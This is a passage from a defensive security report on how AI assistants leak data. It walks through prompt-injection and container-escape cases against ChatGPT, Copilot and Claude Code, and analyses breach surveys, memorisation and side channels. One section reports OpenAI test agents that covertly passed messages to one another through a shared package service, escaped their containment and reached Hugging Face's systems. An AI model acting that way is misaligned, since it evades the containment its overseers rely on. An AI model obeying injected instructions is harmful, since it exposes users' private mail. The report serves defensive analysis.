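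OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT open web addresses only exactly as it had received them. Zvika Babo, a researcher at Radware, then found a way around the rule and reported it as ZombieAgent. OpenAI fixed the bypass in mid-December. It had worked because ChatGPT could still open outside addresses after reading private mail.

### ChatGPT's containers

OpenAI runs the code for some ChatGPT tasks in containers with no ordinary internet access. Researchers have found several gaps in this arrangement, none of which required breaking the container itself.

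Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a post on a security researcher's blog, describes a failure of container isolation in GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that people can publish. All the GPTs that one person used shared a container, so each could read and overwrite files from the others. The container kept users apart but didn't protect a user's files from a GPT that a stranger had published. OpenAI fixed this in May 2024.

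Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how data could leave ChatGPT's container through name lookups, which computers use to find a website's network address. The container blocked ordinary web requests but allowed these lookups, which can carry data out because they pass through other computers. In one demonstration, a GPT posing as a personal doctor read a patient's laboratory results and sent the patient's name and its own medical assessment to an outside server.

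OpenAI's main safeguard for deliberate transfers was to ask the user for approval before data left. No request appeared in this case because the model treated the container as unable to send anything. The approval step depended on the containment it was supposed to supplement, so both failed together. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it had sent the data anywhere, it answered that it had not.

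OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem, and it completed the fix on 20 February 2026. Security MEA's *ChatGPT Data‑Leak Flaw Forces Rethink of AI Vendor Security* reports no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. In Lampson's terms, the designers had left this channel off their list. The layer that failed was containment, which would have closed the channel if it had blocked name lookups or limited them to the names the code needs.

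### The shared service behind the containers

On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research disclosed a gap in the separation between different ChatGPT users' accounts. The Russian news report *Чужую почту в Gmail можно читать с помощью ChatGPT* (CNews, 2026) dates the discovery to June.

Code often needs software packages written by other people. OpenAI didn't want its containers to download them directly from the internet, so it provided an internal package service, using a product called Artifactory. Different users' containers couldn't contact one another, but they could all contact this service. It also let them attach notes to the packages it stored, so one account's container could leave a note that another account's container could read. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes the researchers calling the result "a shared clipboard".

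To read a victim's mail, the attacker had to use the clipboard and also get an instruction into the victim's session. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), the victim might paste in a malicious prompt, continue a conversation that the attacker had shared, or use a GPT with the instruction hidden in its configuration. When the victim next sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it and also collected the attacker's command from the package service, carried it out and left the result there.

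In the demonstration, the command was to read the victim's connected Gmail account. The attacker could reach only what the victim had already connected and allowed, which might also include Google Drive, Microsoft Teams or GitHub. Data-access control therefore limited the loss but did not prevent it, much as in EchoLeak. The victim's one clue, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026), was a small label saying that ChatGPT had talked to Gmail. It appeared beside the answer only after ChatGPT had read the mail.

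The containers failed to keep two users apart because of an access control failure inside OpenAI's own infrastructure. IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* reports that each container held a credential for the package service that allowed it to change the notes as well as read packages. Installing software requires only read access. With a read-only credential, no container could have left a message, and the shared service would have been much less dangerous.

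Lampson's transitivity rule closely fits this case, since the package service was neither trusted nor confined. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to minimise shared mechanisms also applies. A separate package service for each account would have closed the channel too, but it would have taken more work than removing the permission to write.

The channel had stopped working by the time Check Point finished its report, and OpenAI confirmed that it had retired that package service. The published accounts describe a demonstration and name no real victims. Check Point warns that other AI products may have the same design.

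In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents used a similar service in a real breach during an internal cybersecurity test. The agents were research models that were supposed to have little or no contact with the internet or one another. IlSoftware.it, drawing on OpenAI's account, reports that they left messages for one another as files on an internal Artifactory service. They later got the service to make internet requests for them, and their activity reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

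This incident also involved other vulnerabilities, so it isn't the same flaw as the one in ChatGPT. But it shows that a gap of this kind can matter even when no malicious outsider finds it. The agents were pursuing a test that OpenAI had given them, so there was no outsider's instruction for a filter to detect. Containment was the layer meant to keep them within the test.

### Exposures with no manipulated model

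On 20 March 2023, a caching error showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took the service offline and later explained the cause. Its servers sent requests for cached user data through shared connections and matched each answer to a request by its place in the queue. If a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer stayed in the queue and went to the next request on that connection. A server change that morning had caused many more cancellations than usual.

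The software usually rejected a misplaced answer because it was the wrong type of data, but it accepted any that were the right type, such as another customer's billing record.

OpenAI said that payment-related details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period might have been visible to other users. These included names, email addresses, billing addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. OpenAI thought the number of people whose details were actually seen was extremely low. It fixed the bug in the open-source library and added a check that cached data belonged to the user requesting it. That check is a form of data-access control, applied just before data reaches a user, and it would have worked even with the bug still in the library.

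In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, examined the public internet addresses of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and within minutes found a database that required no password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys. Anyone who found it could also have run commands on it. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz contacted the company.

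Either a password or a network rule keeping the database off the public internet would have prevented the DeepSeek exposure, but the database had neither. The case falls between a demonstration and a theft because real users' conversations were open to anyone and Wiz saw some of them, but nobody outside DeepSeek can say who else did.

Copilot's failure with confidential emails is harder to classify. In early 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot Chat had been summarising emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite company policies that should have stopped it. Microsoft detected the problem in January, blamed a coding error and began rolling out a fix in February.

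Microsoft said that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already allowed to see. It was still a data exposure, because the assistant processed emails that companies had set policies to keep from it. The user's own permissions still worked, but the label, the only control that distinguished the user from the assistant, failed. A filter for malicious text or a sandbox around the model would not have prevented this. A second label check on every passage just before it enters the context, regardless of the folder it came from, probably would have.

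CVE-2026-21852, a flaw in how Claude Code loaded projects, exposed the user's API key. Programmers often download projects written by strangers, so Claude Code asks whether they trust a project when they open it. Before version 2.0.65, it read the project's settings first, and those settings could redirect its requests to Anthropic's model to another address. The requests carried the user's key, so a malicious project could obtain it before the programmer had answered.

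The model was not the cause, because Claude Code sent the key before the model was involved. A sandbox around the commands that Claude Code runs would not have helped either, since Claude Code itself sent the request from outside that sandbox. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before sending anything. This protects a careful user but not one who trusts the project too readily. A rule enforced outside the project, allowing the key to go only to addresses that the user or employer has approved, would protect both. The vulnerability record describes what an attacker could have done and does not report a theft.

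### How these cases came to light

Every incident in this section involves a failed layer because failed attacks don't become incidents. If Microsoft's classifier stopped 999 malicious emails out of 1,000, the public would probably hear only about the one that got through. EchoLeak therefore does not show that classifiers seldom work, nor do the ChatGPT cases show that containers seldom do.

The list also reflects what people look for. Security companies gain publicity from breaking a famous assistant, and ChatGPT and Copilot have many users, so their frequent appearance is weak evidence that they are less safe than their competitors. Prompt injection is a popular research subject, but few conference talks cover folders with careless permissions. The salary spreadsheet at the example company could mislead or embarrass people for years without appearing in any public record.

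Disclosed incidents also exclude undetected thefts. "No known exploitation" is reassuring if the vendor has complete records and has searched them, but several of these attacks were designed to show the victim an ordinary-looking answer.

The cases still show that a given failure is possible and that a given control did not prevent it. The table's column on which control would have prevented each incident is less certain, because its entries are inferences from the published mechanism and nobody has rerun the incidents with that control in place.

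| Case | What happened to data | Layer that failed | Layer that would probably have held | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Demonstration | Input filtering, link removal and the browser's allowlist | Containment that loads only signed image addresses | Microsoft changed its servers and the handling of outside content. |
| Reprompt, 2026 | Demonstration | Containment that checked only the first request | Containment that checks every request | Microsoft repaired Copilot. |
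| SearchLeak, 2026 | Demonstration | Handling of text in links, and two web bugs | Confirmation before a link can start a prompt, and containment of server requests | Microsoft mitigated the chain. |
| Gemini calendar, 2026 | Demonstration | Input filtering, and no check on who could read the new event | Information-flow control | Google repaired Gemini. |
| ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, 2025 | Demonstrations | Containment at the provider | No outside web requests after reading private mail | OpenAI restricted web addresses, then fixed the bypass. |
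| ChatGPT name lookups, 2026 | Demonstration | Containment | Containment that covers lookups | OpenAI closed the channel. |
| ChatGPT cross-account channel, 2026 | Demonstration | Containment, and write access to a shared service | A read-only credential or a separate service per account | OpenAI retired the package service. |
| OpenAI test agents, 2026 | Breach of Hugging Face's systems | Containment | Containment that covers the package service, though other flaws played a part | OpenAI moved to contain the agents. |
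| ChatGPT cache, 2023 | Real customers' details exposed | Data-access control, through a code fault | A check that each record belongs to the requester | OpenAI patched the library and added that check. |
| DeepSeek database, 2025 | Real conversations left open; other access unknown | Data-access control and network containment | Either a password or a network restriction | DeepSeek closed the database. |
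| Copilot and confidential emails, 2026 | Copilot processed real emails against policy | Data-access control by label | A second label check before text enters the context | Microsoft corrected the code. |
| Claude Code project loading, 2026 | Possible theft of a key | Approval that came too late, and no limit on where the key could go | An allowlist that the project can't change | Anthropic made Claude Code wait for the user's approval. |

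## Vulnerability databases and breach surveys

A dozen well-known incidents are too few to show which failures are common. Vulnerability databases and breach surveys cover hundreds or thousands of cases, though with much less detail about each. Prompt injection accounts for a much smaller share of these cases than of the experiments.

### Two ways to label a flaw

GitHub can publish a security advisory for a flaw in an open-source package, listing the affected versions, the severity and the type of defect. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related software. They excluded 35 whose packages had little to do with language models, drew a random 100 from the other 260, and labelled them by hand.

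The study combines two classifications. The first, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), is a public catalogue of types of software defect. A CVE number identifies one flaw in one product, while a CWE number identifies the kind of mistake behind it. The second is a list of ten risks in language model applications, published by OWASP, a foundation that works on software security. The list's categories describe how a whole application becomes exposed.

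Suppose the example company's assistant has a calculator tool, and a customer's email gets the model to write a malicious formula that the tool runs as a program. The CWE label would be code injection, because the tool treated outside text as code. On OWASP's list, the same flaw could count as prompt injection (the email steered the model), improper output handling (nothing checked the formula) and excessive agency (a tool meant for arithmetic could run any program). GitHub's advisories have a field for the CWE label but none for whether a model was involved, so Shifat and colleagues had to work that out from the descriptions.

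### Familiar defects

Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of coding mistake. The table covers the ten most frequent CWE types in the 295 advisories, with related types combined. An advisory can have several labels. The last two columns are inferences from how each defect works.

| Defect | Labels | What would prevent it | What would limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection: outside text becomes part of a system command | 41 | Fixed commands that keep outside text separate | A sandbox |
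| Code injection: a program runs outside text as code | 24 | Accepting only a short list of operations | A sandbox |
| Unsafe deserialisation: loading a saved file runs code hidden in it | 22 | A file format that can't contain code | A sandbox |
| Cross-site scripting: a web page runs an attacker's text in a visitor's browser | 19 | Converting the text to a harmless form before display | An allowlist of addresses the page may contact |
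| Path traversal: a file name leads outside the permitted folder | 18 | A path check | A container that holds only the permitted folder |
| SQL injection | 11 | A parameterised query | A database account with narrow read permissions |
| Resource exhaustion: a request uses up memory or computing time | 37 | Limits on size and time | Usually no data to protect |

Fixed rules would prevent most of these defects, and containment would usually limit the damage from the rest. A classifier that looks for malicious prose would do little about a crafted file name or model file. As the last row shows, many advisories have nothing to do with data exposure, since a request that freezes a server doesn't reveal what is on it.

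About a fifth of the advisories had no fix when the researchers collected them. Users of those packages could not solve the problem by updating, so they had to contain the software or stop using it.

The OWASP labels are harder to match to layers. Of the 100 hand-labelled advisories, 44 had the supply chain label, 20 excessive agency, 18 prompt injection, 17 sensitive information disclosure and 17 uncontrolled resource use. Thirty-seven had more than one label.

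Supply chain risks are weaknesses in the models, data, tools and packages that an application depends on. This label ranks first partly because the sample includes flaws in open-source packages, which are supply chain problems for everyone who builds on those packages. The defects under this label call for different controls. The most common, with nine cases, was operating system command injection, which calls for fixed rules and a sandbox. In six cases, a service performed a sensitive function without requiring callers to sign in, which is an access control failure.

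Excessive agency corresponds more closely to data-access control and containment, because it means that a model had more permissions or freedom than its work required. Of the 18 prompt injection advisories, ten were also labeled excessive agency, ten were labeled improper output handling, and seven had both labels, so 13 had at least one. In those 13 cases, ordinary code downstream of the model could have blocked the resulting action even if a detector had missed the attacker's text.

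These percentages are approximate because a random sample of 100 has a margin of error of several points either way, and some labels are a matter of judgement. The two people who assigned the labels did agree substantially, though, before discussing their differences.

### Flaws that need a model

An advisory about AI software may describe a flaw that an attacker can exploit without involving the model. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, tried to separate these flaws from those that depend on the model's behavior. They took 230 open-source components from huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in AI software, and gathered 2,888 vulnerabilities in them from three public databases. Five researchers then reconstructed how an attacker would exploit each one.

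The resulting dataset, LiLCVE, has 116 vulnerabilities. Ma and colleagues judged the other 2,772 they reviewed to be unrelated to language models. Attackers need the model to exploit 41 of the 116. The other 75 are in systems that use language models, but an attacker can bypass the model, for example by sending a malicious file name straight to the program. In an earlier dataset of 1,229 vulnerabilities from the AI supply chain, Ma and colleagues counted only 11 that required a model to exploit.

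The share of flaws that need a model is 1.4% (41 of 2,888) or 35% (41 of 116), depending on which flaws the total includes. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for AI software in general. Shifat and colleagues found 226 advisories in one year for packages whose main purpose involves language models, so LiLCVE's 116 must rest on much narrower criteria. Ma and colleagues also excluded cases with insufficient evidence from the 41.

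The 41 cases are more useful for showing what goes wrong after an attacker has influenced a model. In 20, the surrounding program ran code or a formula that the model had written. In seven, it ran a database query from the model, and in another seven, the model chose a privileged action or supplied its details. In the last seven, software displayed or interpreted the model's output unsafely. All these programs trusted model output that they should have treated as outside input. A fixed rule or a sandbox could often have stopped the attack even if nobody recognised the malicious prompt.

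Ma and colleagues report that 51.2% of these flaws had the highest severity rating, a larger share than in the other groups they examined, though the paper gives conflicting figures for the size of the gap. The flaws were also hard to repair automatically. When the researchers gave LiLCVE to AI coding agents, an average of 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. For example, a patch that rejects everything the model writes can stop an attack, but it also breaks the feature.

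OpenClaw's record of more than 100 CVEs by May 2026 points in the same direction, though less clearly. Pirch and colleagues report that 41 were high-severity, but these totals don't show which layer was at fault. A CVE count also wouldn't normally include malicious skills, because a hostile add-on is not a defect in OpenClaw's own code. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of such skills for OpenClaw in February 2026.

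### What the breach surveys measured

The two best-known breach surveys collect their evidence in different ways.

IBM (2026) based its latest *Cost of a Data Breach* report on 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute carried out the research, including 3,558 interviews, according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026). Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on case records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, police forces and insurers. It covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025.

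Verizon and IBM define a breach differently. Verizon counts only incidents in which data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorised party. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* defines a breach as an event that potentially puts confidential records at risk. An open database that nobody is known to have accessed could therefore count as a breach for IBM but not for Verizon.

In the 2026 edition of IBM's survey, 21% of organisations reported a security incident involving an AI model or application, up from 13% a year earlier. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of these organisations lacked "proper AI access controls", compared with 97% in 2025.

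The 92% without access controls is a share of the roughly 126 organisations that had an AI incident (21% of 602). Across all 602, only 40%, or about 241, used access controls on AI models and data. If both figures measured the same thing, about 10 of the organisations with an AI incident had controls (8% of 126), compared with about 231 of the other 476 (49%). That gap is too large to dismiss as a general lack of controls.

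IBM's figure doesn't show that missing controls caused the incidents. People whose AI system has just been breached are likely to decide that its controls were not "proper". Emerging Europe reports that the term covers both role-based permissions, which limit what a user may read, and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at sign-in and makes it harder for someone else to pose as that user. The figure doesn't show which of these was missing. IBM also sells identity and access products, so it has an interest in the result.

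Not every AI incident exposed data. In the 2025 edition, only 31% of organisations with an incident involving approved AI reported unauthorised access to sensitive data. Organisations could name more than one type of AI incident. Prompt injection was named by 17%, while the largest category, at 30%, was supply chain compromise, which included applications, plug-ins and APIs. In 2026, compromised connections of this kind and badly configured cloud services were the most common, at 27% each.

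*Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon's own summary, reports that attackers first got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches, more than by any other route. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited, and the median time to do so was 43 days. These figures support the view that ordinary defects matter. The summary's main findings don't include the share of AI breaches in which access controls were missing, so they can't be used to confirm IBM's 92%.

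Verizon examined weak passwords and misconfigured permissions in outside suppliers' cloud accounts and found that fixing half of these problems took almost eight months. The finding is not specific to AI systems, but an assistant that runs on a cloud account or relies on a supplier can have the same weaknesses.

Both surveys also cover user disclosure, which the advisories could hardly record because it requires no defect. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes Verizon's finding that 67% of users reached AI services from corporate devices through non-corporate accounts. They submitted source code more often than any other type of data. Security Point Break (2026) traces Verizon's findings on unapproved AI to records from data-loss-prevention tools, which monitor what employees send. These records are separate from Verizon's count of breaches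 and can't cover employees whose companies don't use such tools.

In IBM's survey, 43% of organisations reported a security incident involving AI tools that staff used without approval, up from 20%. According to Emerging Europe, 49% of those incidents led to data loss or compromise. IBM recruits a different set of organisations each year, so some of the increase may come from the change of sample or from companies looking harder for such incidents.

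### Why the experiments and the records differ

The figures below are not directly comparable, but they show how differently researchers and record-keepers have distributed their attention.

| Source | What it counts | Share involving manipulation of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 85 research papers on agent security | About two-thirds, including other input weaknesses |
| Shifat and colleagues | 100 advisories for open-source packages | 18% labelled prompt injection |
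| Ma and colleagues | 116 vulnerabilities in systems that use language models | 35% need the model |
| IBM, 2025 edition | Organisations with an AI security incident | 17% reported prompt injection |

Some of the difference comes from what researchers find worth studying. Prompt injection is new and has no complete fix, while it is already well established that parameterised queries stop SQL injection. The number of papers on a problem is therefore a poor guide to how often it occurs.

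The records have the opposite bias. An advisory tells users which version to avoid, but users of a hosted service such as Microsoft 365 Copilot have no version to update. The provider may fix many faults without telling anyone, and the public then sees only those that outside researchers publish. All the advisories in Shifat and colleagues' study concern packages that people install themselves, so it largely misses the assistants most office workers use.

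Prompt injection is also hard to record in a system built around patches. A maintainer can fix a tool that runs the model's output as code, and the advisory will describe code injection. But if the model follows instructions in a malicious email and forwards a contract through a working mail tool, there may be no faulty code to report.

Nobody has measured how large this bias is, but simple arithmetic shows how large it would have to be. Let s be the recorded share of prompt injection, and suppose that other flaws are k times as likely to be recorded. The true share is then

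ks / (ks + 1 − s).

If prompt injection accounts for 18% of recorded flaws, its true share is 31% if other flaws are twice as likely to be recorded, and 52% if they are five times as likely. It would make up two-thirds of all flaws only if other flaws were about nine times as likely to be recorded. A factor of two seems quite plausible, and a factor of nine is hard to rule out for hosted assistants.

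IBM's survey is a partial check on the vulnerability databases because it doesn't depend on advisories and it includes hosted products. In 2025, services hosted by an outside vendor were the most common source of AI incidents, at 29%. Prompt injection still ranked below supply chain compromise, so missing advisories probably don't fully explain its lower ranking in the databases.

Surveys have limits too, because they rely on what people noticed and remember. Half of the organisations in IBM's 2025 survey learned of their breach from an outsider or the attacker, but an organisation may not hear from either about a quiet leak through an assistant. Interviewees included chief executives and finance staff, who may not know exactly how an attack worked. Among organisations with an AI incident, 24% reported model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers.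 That is surprisingly high for a technique that plays no part in the best-known public cases, and some interviewees may have used the term loosely.

IBM warns that its sample is not statistical, so margins of error don't apply, and that it probably favours organisations with mature security programmes. Such organisations may have better controls than most but may also notice more incidents, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

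The records are therefore most informative for a company that runs open-source AI software itself. Many of the flaws in that software are likely to be ordinary ones that an attacker can exploit without deceiving a model. A company that buys a hosted assistant relies on the provider to fix most such flaws, and no public database will list the company's careless folder permissions or cases where its staff paste customer data into other chatbots.

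## Which control fits which failure

The table rates each layer against each of the nine failure classes. The ratings assume that the control is built correctly. "Limits" also covers a control that reduces the number of successful attacks. "Strong", "moderate" and "weak" describe the evidence, not the control, so there can be strong evidence that a control does nothing. "Theory" means the rating follows from how the control works.

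| Failure class | Input filtering | Data-access control | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | Limits (experiments, strong) | Limits (theory and experiments, strong) | Prevents theft if no usable route out remains (theory, strong; experiments, moderate) |
| Over-broad read | No effect (theory, strong) | Prevents if the permissions are right (theory, strong) | No effect (theory, strong) |
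| Cross-user mix-up | No effect (theory, strong) | Prevents (theory and an incident, moderate) | Limits (incidents, moderate) |
| Exposed service | No effect (theory, strong) | Prevents (theory, strong; an incident, moderate) | Prevents (theory, strong; an incident, moderate) |
| Code flaw | Prevents if a fixed rule covers the flaw (theory, strong) | Limits (theory, moderate) | Limits (theory and experiments, moderate) |
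| Reachable secret | Limits (theory, weak) | Limits (theory, moderate) | Prevents (experiments, moderate) |
| User disclosure | Limits, or detects if it only raises alerts (theory, weak) | Limits (theory, weak) | No effect (theory, strong) |
| Memorised data | Limits (experiments, moderate) | Limits (theory, moderate) | No effect (theory, strong) |
| Side channel | No effect (theory, strong) | No effect (theory, strong) | Limits if it separates caches (theory, moderate) |

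### Where the three layers work

Containment should be the main defense against an injected instruction, because a rule limiting where data can be sent applies however the attacker words the email. An attacker may still get data out through an approved destination, so the best second control is narrow read access, which leaves a hijacked assistant less to send. Information-flow control combines the two. A schema check can't help, because a malicious email is as well-formed as any other.

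Only data-access control stops an over-broad read. The company has to correct the permissions on the salary spreadsheet's folder and check permissions before each search. Sensitivity labels are a useful second check within the same layer. Filters and sandboxes can't help, because the request isn't malicious and the answer goes to the person who asked.

For a cross-user mix-up, the best control is an ownership check on each record just before the user sees it. This works whatever caused the mix-up. Separate caches and processes for each user are the next best control, because a shared service can still reconnect them. Input filtering doesn't help, because the finance director's mail looks as harmless as the sales manager's.

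Either a sign-in requirement or a network restriction keeps outsiders out of an exposed service. A company should use both, in case an administrator switches one off by mistake. A prompt filter can't protect a database that anyone can query directly, because those queries bypass the filter.

Code flaws call for fixed rules and quick software updates, with a sandbox to limit the damage from flaws nobody has found yet. An injection classifier does little against code flaws.

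If an agent can reach a secret, the first control should be to move the secret outside the agent's sandbox and have a broker add it to approved requests. The second is to use a key with narrow permissions that expires soon. An injection classifier is the least useful control, because the agent may open the wrong folder during ordinary work, without any injection to detect.

Memorised data, side channels and user disclosure largely escape all three layers.

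### Memorised data: how much can people extract?

A model has memorised a text if training made it unusually likely to produce that text. Extraction means getting the model to output it. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test. The researcher takes 100 tokens (words or fragments of words) from the training data, gives the model the first 50, and counts a success if it produces the other 50 exactly.

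*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) reports a similar test on personal information. The researchers took 483 hand-verified email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify computers on the internet) from a public training set. They then gave Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on that set, up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. The model completed 13.6% of the items exactly, with a rate of almost 20% for email addresses and under 5% for phone numbers. The smallest model they tested, about a fortieth of the size, completed 2.7%.

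Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that many such successes are guesses. If the prompt mentions Anna Berg and her employer's web address, a model can work out her email address without having memorised it. They measure this help as

c = length of the longest string that prompt and target share / length of the target.

In a test of three multilingual models in 32 languages, the largest reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. The average c was 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for the others. Among addresses with c below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero.

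This condition may exclude some real memorisation, because a high c shows that the model could have guessed, not that it did. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose a more direct test, which compares each training text with similar texts that the model can't have memorised. Suppose there are N comparison texts, and a text's score is the probability that the model produces it. Then

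p = (1 + number of comparison texts that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

If a training text outscores all 99 comparison texts, its p-value is 1/100, so a researcher who accepts a 1% false-positive rate can call it memorised.

The open model OLMo 2 32B correctly completed 7.54% of 10-token endings from Wikipedia text in its training data. Many phone numbers and email addresses are about that length. The model also completed 1.84% of endings from Wikipedia text it had never trained on, so about 24% of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. Subramani and colleagues' 13.6% has no such baseline, so it probably overstates memorisation by an unknown amount.

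A model can also memorise text that nobody will ever extract. Cooper and colleagues tested the open model Llama 3.1 70B on books and found that a probability as low as 10⁻²¹ of generating a passage, or 10⁻²⁷ for some books, was enough to show that the model had memorised it. An attacker making a billion attempts a second would need about 30,000 years, on average, to obtain a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. They therefore call text extractable only if the model is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts. A company needs this narrower measure to decide whether a model is safe to release.

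Commercial products' safeguards against repeating training text don't always work. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They didn't need to defeat any safeguard in Gemini or Grok. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less of the text.

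These models are now old, and a famous novel, which may appear many times in the training data, is much easier to extract than one customer's phone number. The results still show that filtering prompts and answers shouldn't be the main protection for private text.

Access control can't do much either, because a trained model has no separate record of the former customer's phone number that a rule could lock. The company can only restrict the whole model to people who are allowed to read all of its training data. Containment doesn't help, because the model reveals the number in an ordinary answer.

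### Removing private text before training

Removing duplicates from the training data greatly reduces how much of it a model reproduces, because models reproduce repeated text far more often. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that text occurring ten times in the training data was generated about 1,000 times as often as text occurring once. A model trained on deduplicated data reproduced about one-twentieth as much training text as one trained on the original data.

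The deduplication in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) removed exact repeats of at least 50 tokens. If a customer's phone number appears in 30 support tickets with different text around it, all 30 copies could survive. The paper cautions that the method is not enough to remove data such as bank passwords and medical records, which should never be in training data.

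A company can also search its training data for private text and delete it. Subramani and colleagues recommend aggressive filtering, but their results show that accurate filtering is hard. Their rules flagged about 1.28 million possible US phone numbers in the training set, of which they estimate only 278,000, or 22%, were real. The rules did better on email addresses, with an estimated 77% of those flagged being real. The researchers did not measure how many real items the rules missed.

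Deleting some people's data can expose other people's. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, trained the older model GPT-2 XL on text containing email addresses, each appearing once. They extracted some addresses, deleted those from the data and retrained. The same 25,000 prompts then produced addresses that had not come out before. The researchers had to repeat the process four times before no new addresses appeared. Retraining without deleting anything exposed fewer addresses, so chance doesn't explain the effect.

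Adding data had a similar effect. A model trained on all the addresses revealed 283 of them, while one trained on half revealed 57. A company that deletes a customer's data on request should therefore test the retrained model for everyone's data, not just that customer's.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It adds random noise during training so that no single record can affect the model much. Let M be the training procedure, D and D′ two datasets that differ in one record, and S any set of possible resulting models. The guarantee is

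P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ,

where ε and δ are small numbers chosen in advance. If ε is 0.5 and δ is negligible, one record can multiply a probability by at most about 1.65. Ten records can multiply it by up to about 148, so someone who appears in many tickets gets much less protection unless the company treats all of their tickets as one record. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports no detectable memorisation in a model trained this way from the start, but the model was less useful than models trained without the guarantee.

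It would be simpler for the example company to keep its support tickets in the document store and let the assistant search them than to train a model on them. An access rule then covers the customer's phone number, and the company can delete the number without retraining a model. The company still has to find every copy in indexes and caches, but that is easier than removing a number from a trained model.

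### Side channels

Encryption hides a message's content but not its length or when it was sent. Many assistants send an answer one token at a time, so the size of each encrypted packet reveals the length of a token. In 2024, Roy Weiss and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University used these lengths to reconstruct 29% of an assistant's answers and infer the topic of 55%.

Padding, which adds meaningless bytes to each packet, makes short and long tokens look alike, but it doesn't hide the number of packets or the pauses between them. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers described Whisper Leak, an attack that uses packet sizes and timings to recognise whether a conversation is about a chosen topic. They tested it on 28 models and tried three countermeasures: random padding, sending several tokens together, and adding dummy packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely.

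To hide the pattern fully, a provider would have to send packets of one size at a fixed rate and make every answer appear the same length. A two-line answer would then take as long to finish as a two-page one. Sending the whole answer at once adds less overhead and hides the individual tokens, but it doesn't hide the total length, and the sales manager has to wait longer for the first word.

Shared caches leak information through response times. A provider may store its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them to respond faster when another prompt begins the same way. If customers share the cache, a stranger can guess how a prompt begins and use the response time to check whether somebody recently sent a prompt with that beginning. In 2025, Chenchen Gu and colleagues at Stanford found evidence that seven companies selling access to models shared caches between users.

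Giving each customer a separate cache prevents one customer from testing guesses about another's prompts. It doesn't stop a customer's sales manager from testing guesses about the finance director's prompts. Preventing that would require a separate cache for each user. Smaller caches save less work, so the provider's costs go up. The attacker must guess a fairly long stretch of text exactly, so standard wording is much easier to confirm than an unusual contract term.

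Padding and cache separation are mostly up to the provider, so a company that buys a hosted assistant can only ask about them. The company's own filters and access rules don't help, because an eavesdropper sends nothing to the assistant and opens no documents. These studies show that side-channel attacks can work under test conditions, but don't establish how often anyone uses them against real companies.

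### User disclosure

When an employee pastes a customer list into a free chatbot to tidy it up, the best main control is to provide an approved service. If the company just blocks the chatbot, the employee still needs to tidy the list and can probably use the chatbot on a personal phone. The contract for the approved service should forbid the provider from training on the company's data and limit how long it keeps prompts. The employee can still paste the list, but it now goes to a company that is allowed to receive it.

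The IBM and Verizon figures don't show whether providing an approved service reduces leaks, so the case for providing one rests on reasoning. People may also not use an approved service if it is slower or less capable than the free one.

Outbound scanning of prompts comes second. The scanner can look for exact matches when the company knows which data it is protecting. For example, the scanner can store a fingerprint (a short code computed from the text) for each row of the customer list and look for matching rows in a prompt. This catches a direct copy with few false alarms but misses a summary.

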